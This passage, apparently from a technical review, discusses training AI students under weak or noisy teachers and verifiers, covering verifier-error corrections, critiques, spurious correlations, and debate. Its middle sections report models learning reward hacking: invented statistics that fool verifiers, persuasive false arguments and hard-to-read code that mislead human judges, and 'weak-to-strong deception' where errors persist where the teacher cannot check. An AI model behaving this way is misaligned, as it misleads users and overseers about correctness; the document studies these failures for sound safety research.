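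Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections for such errors. The first replaces the reward with one that is right on average. If the two error rates are known, this can be done with

corrected reward = (reward − share of wrong answers accepted) / difference.

For the first verifier, a reward of 1 becomes 1.5 and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.17. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0. The correction doesn't identify which individual rewards were mistaken, and it magnifies their random variation as well as the average gap between right and wrong answers. The second correction reweights the training updates so they point in the right direction on average. It requires only the share of right answers that the verifier rejects, which the researchers estimate during training by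 re-examining some rejected answers. Both corrections improved reasoning with artificial and real verifier errors, and the second was more stable when there were many errors.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether training collapses once the noise passes some threshold, and models the verifier with the same two error rates. It also cites earlier evidence that an imbalance between the two kinds of error can leave a model's answers with very little variety. The threshold above assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. But real verifiers accept some kinds of wrong answer much more often than others, and a student can learn to produce those.

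### Critiques and refinements

A reward shows only whether an answer succeeded, while a critique can identify where it went wrong. Suppose a solution has ten steps with four options at each. A student that learns only whether the whole solution is right may have to search through about a million combinations (4¹⁰). If a critique always identifies the first wrong step, the student can correct one step at a time and needs at most about 40 attempts. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. In its method, Critique-GRPO, when all the student's first attempts at a question fail, the student reads critiques and rewrites its answers. The method then trains the student on both the original and rewritten answers.

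Step-by-step critiques can help a stuck student much more than accurate right-or-wrong labels, even when many of the critiques are flawed. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters still failed about 29% of its training questions on all four attempts. It corrected 7.1% of these questions when told only that its answer was wrong, and 6.9% when also given the correct final answer. With step-by-step critiques written by a model, it corrected 55.4%, although only 60% of those critiques were valid.

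This doesn't show that a weaker critic can teach a stronger student. When Critique-GRPO uses rule-based rewards, a program compares the student's answers with known correct ones, so the student also learns from an answer key. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the student had no weaker teacher. It wrote its own critiques and scored 16.7 points higher on the AIME 2024 maths competition, or five more questions out of 30, than with ordinary reinforcement learning. A direct test would use a weaker critic and keep the answer key out of both the critiques and the rewards.

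## Mistakes the student inherits or exploits

A verifier that accepts few wrong answers on average may still accept one kind nearly every time. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, but 5% of the wrong answers cite an invented statistic, and it accepts 95% of those. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers with invented statistics more often than right answers, so the student learns to produce them. By the end of training, the same verifier accepts nearly all of the student's wrong answers.

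A student trained on fixed labels can copy a teacher's consistent mistakes, such as marking spam that mentions an invoice as genuine. The teacher made those mistakes before the student started, and training doesn't create new ones. When a student is instead trained on the teacher's approval, its own answers determine which mistakes the teacher makes, and training moves it towards answers that the teacher wrongly approves.

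### Copying a shortcut

Consistent mistakes often come from a spurious correlation, in which a feature usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. In Waterbirds, a standard image dataset for studying this problem, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The rule "water in the background means a waterbird" is right for 4,555 of 4,795 training images, or 95%. On a test set in which all four combinations of bird and background are equally common, it is right half the time. The images that break the rule, such as waterbirds on land, form the minority group.

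Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied when a student can outperform its teacher on data with spurious correlations. The answer depends on the minority group's share of the teacher's clean training data and its share of the images the teacher labels for the student. Their theory assumes that both models are linear and use pretrained features, and that the teacher's features mix object and background more than the student's do. With enough teacher-labelled examples, the student always improves on the teacher if the two shares are equal, but if they differ, it may do worse than the teacher however many labels it gets.

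The simplest case has a teacher with one background feature and a student whose background features have nothing in common with it. On a balanced test, with unlimited teacher labels, their errors are proportional to

teacher: 2 + (½ − teacher's share)² × D

student: 1 + (student's share − teacher's share)² × D,

where D is the squared distance between the two groups divided by the variance within each. The table uses D = 20.

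| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 5% | 2 | 5.05 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |

In the last two rows, balancing the student's data makes the student five times worse. A fitted line is most accurate near the middle of the data used to fit it, so the teacher is most accurate for the average background in its own data. The student can't represent the teacher's background feature, so it learns the teacher's answer for the average background in the student's data. Those answers are most accurate when the two averages match.

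The theory covers a mild form of the problem, in which the teacher's mistakes come only from having a limited number of noisy labels. With unlimited labels, the teacher would ignore the background. The formulas don't describe the mistakes of a teacher that has firmly learned "water means waterbird".

#### Experiments with ten pairs of image models

Liu and colleagues tested ten teacher–student pairs, drawn from five pretrained image models, on Waterbirds and three similar collections. In one collection, cats usually appear indoors and dogs outdoors. The researchers trained only the final layer of each model and tested it on balanced data.

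When the teacher was trained on balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the student's gain over its teacher in 36 of 40 combinations of model pair and dataset. When the minority share in the teacher's data was 5% or less, raising the student's share to 50% reduced the gain in 32 of 40. The experiments support the surprising part of the theory, though with exceptions. More balanced data may therefore not help a student whose teacher is biased and can't be retrained.

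The researchers also tried a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group an example belongs to. After the usual training, they kept the examples on which the student was most confident and trained it again on the teacher's labels for those. They used the generalised cross-entropy loss,

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If the student gives a label a probability of 1%, ordinary cross-entropy is 4.6, while this loss is 1.4 when q is 0.7. A wrong label that the student strongly rejects therefore has less influence.

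Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The other three all involved a biased teacher and balanced student data. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. On Waterbirds, retraining also helped more than the confidence loss from Burns and colleagues' experiments.

With a biased teacher, the examples the student was most confident about came almost entirely from the majority group, and the teacher had labelled nearly all of them correctly. The remedy therefore works partly by discarding minority examples, where the teacher's labels are less reliable. Even so, accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds rose by a relative 32%, perhaps because the student's pretrained features already separated the bird from its background. The researchers tried different values of q and different shares of examples to keep, and choosing the best combination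 normally requires clean labels, ideally from both groups.

### When the test data come from elsewhere

Changing the data can also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to the teacher. For example, Le and colleagues found that weak labels accounted for less than half of the shortfall they measured in their reward models on new preference datasets.

Filters that decide which labels to trust can also become less reliable on data unlike their training data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured the calibration error of their trust functions, which is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of correct labels. The error was 0.02 for chess, where the function was used on the same kind of data it had learned from, and 0.11 when a function trained on MATH problems scored answers to the harder Omni-MATH problems. Chess and math are different tasks, so the change in data may not explain the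 whole difference. But with an average gap of 11 points, someone who keeps only labels scored above 90% could find that well over 10% of them are wrong.

### Approval without correctness

When people judge answers under time pressure, a student can gain approval by becoming more accurate or more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

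One task was to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program. The students were two models with 7 billion parameters. Three automatic rewards stood in for human judgement during training:

- a reward model trained on people's ratings of arguments about such stories;
- a reward model trained on general chat preferences;
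- for programs, whether the code passed the two easiest tests.

The researchers chose the third reward because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

People then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer about a story, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

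| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. A judge guessing between two options would be wrong half the time, so the judges in the first column ended up doing worse than chance.

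The judges tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on stories both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for actually being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

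The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed any of the judge's own tests.

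#### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training setup made misleading answers likely. In the code for the story task, they found that the reward models weren't given the story, so they couldn't check an answer against it. The code also cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the student. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

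A student in that position can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by sounding better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the student answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, replaced the Llama 2 student with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. In the original study, accuracy had barely changed from about 50%.

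The critique attributes the original result entirely to the missing information, but its own experiments don't support that. When the researchers brought back the problems with missing information and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new student or the new prompt must have removed part of the original effect. Most of the gain in accuracy still came from the full story.

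The critique also covers only part of the original evidence. Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human judges. For programming, they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off for being too long, and that the student's programs were limited to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. But the researchers say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programs. Programming is therefore the better evidence for the original claim, although it rests on ten judges, and the increase in their error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

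The original researchers reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text.

This is a reasonable model of a weak teacher, but the student also lacked the information it needed. The story experiments show what can happen when a student can't find the right answer and its judge can't check it. They are much weaker evidence about a capable student that could earn approval by being right, which is the usual case in weak-to-strong generalisation.

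### Good behaviour only where the teacher can judge

A student might also behave well on questions the teacher understands and badly on the rest. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, call this weak-to-strong deception. Their students learned from a weaker model which of two responses was less harmful. The researchers compared three versions of the training:

- **No conflict.** The student trains only on the teacher's labels.
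- **Explicit conflict.** Whenever the student favours the more harmful response, an extra term in the loss rewards it for doing so.
- **Implicit conflict.** The student also trains on 4,000 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful response.

The deception score is calculated from the test questions that the student got right without a conflict and wrong with one. It is the share of these questions on which the strong model knows the answer and the weak one doesn't. A model counts as knowing an answer if, after training on clean labels, it gives the right response a probability of at least 75%. If the conflict causes 200 new mistakes and 60 of them are on questions that only the strong model knows, the score is 30%.

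Yang and colleagues found such mistakes in almost all their experiments, and the scores were higher when the gap between teacher and student was larger. Bootstrapping, which trains an intermediate model first, only partly reduced the problem.

The obvious objection is that the researchers built in the conflict, and the explicit version shows how much this matters. For a single example, let w be the probability the teacher gives to the harmless response. Once the student's own probability falls below 50%, the extra term applies, and the loss is lowest when that probability equals

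w / (1 + α),

where α is the strength of the conflict. The main experiments used α = 0.5, so the student's best prediction stays below 50% whenever w is less than 75%. That is also the cut-off for saying that the teacher doesn't know the answer. The loss therefore makes mistakes persist on the questions that count as unknown to the teacher, and corrects them on the others. A student needs no information about what its teacher knows to produce this pattern. Yang and colleagues report similar patterns with other cut-offs, which is expected if the pull from the teacher's labels simply weakens as the teacher becomes less certain.

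The implicit version is more realistic, because developers train models to be both helpful and harmless. But a larger gap between the models can raise the score even if the new mistakes fall at random. If the weak model knows 40% of the answers and the strong model knows those and another 20%, about 20% of random mistakes will be on questions only the strong model knows. That share rises to about 50% if the strong model knows another 50% of the answers instead of 20%.

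The experiments show a danger that doesn't depend on any intention to deceive. A second goal that competes with a weak teacher's labels can do the most damage where the teacher is unsure and would struggle to notice it.

### Why averaging doesn't help

Averaging can't remove a shortcut that every label shares, and adding teachers helps less as models' mistakes grow more alike.

Averaging the approval of several judges can be worse than relying on one. Suppose an invented statistic fools each of five independent judges 60% of the time. A majority of them will approve it 68% of the time. If it fools each judge less than half the time, the panel helps at first. But training a student on the panel's approval will push it toward answers that fool most of the judges.

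### Independent evidence and selected clean labels

Correcting a shortcut that the student copied from its teacher requires information that doesn't depend on the same feature. For spam that mentions an invoice, records of whether recipients later reported the email could provide this. Another judge who reads the text in the same way would add little.

Clean labels help most when the experimenter chooses which cases to label. If the minority group makes up 5% of the data, 100 random labels will include about five minority examples. For a student that is 70% accurate on that group, an accuracy estimate from five examples has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Labeling 50 examples from each group instead reduces it to about 6.5 points. But the experimenter first has to suspect which feature the teacher relies on, and comparing the student's answers with the teacher's won't reveal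 the shortcut if the student has copied it.

A useful check on a student trained on approval is to compare its approval before and after training with its correctness, as measured by judges with enough time or a complete set of tests. With 250 outputs from each model, the standard error of a change in approval is at most about 4.5 points, so a 14-point rise without a similar rise in correctness would stand out from sampling noise.

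Examining the student's internal workings may not replace this check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a probe of their trained model's activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but theirs did little better than guessing on their model's programs.

### Helping the judge

A judge can also make fewer mistakes when it has better information. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, for example, the reward model could check answers against the full story.

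Debate can help a judge who can't check everything alone. One model defends an answer and another attacks it, so an opponent may point out a false claim that the judge would have missed. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* used debate to improve a weak teacher's labels. For each science question and proposed answer, one assistant model argued that the answer was right and another that it was wrong. After several rounds, the weak teacher read both sides' final arguments and labelled the answer, and the student trained on those labels. The gains were reportedly limited.

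*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests how much debate helps when the judge is especially weak. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model gives the feedback. The researchers prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. They compared three formats: one model's answer alone, the answer followed by an opponent's reply, and the same exchange with a final response from the first model.

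The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable during training with the longest format and least reliable with the answer alone. The students' accuracy on separate validation problems followed the same order. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, the third turn gave no advantage because the judge was already reliable with two.

Extra turns therefore seem to help most when the judge has the most room to improve, though the researchers call the evidence tentative. Debate also didn't make up for the judge's weakness, since the weakened judge was still much less reliable than the normal judge when both saw an answer and one reply. An opponent can point out a false claim, but the judge still has to recognise which side is right. Two debaters built from the same model may also miss the same mistake.
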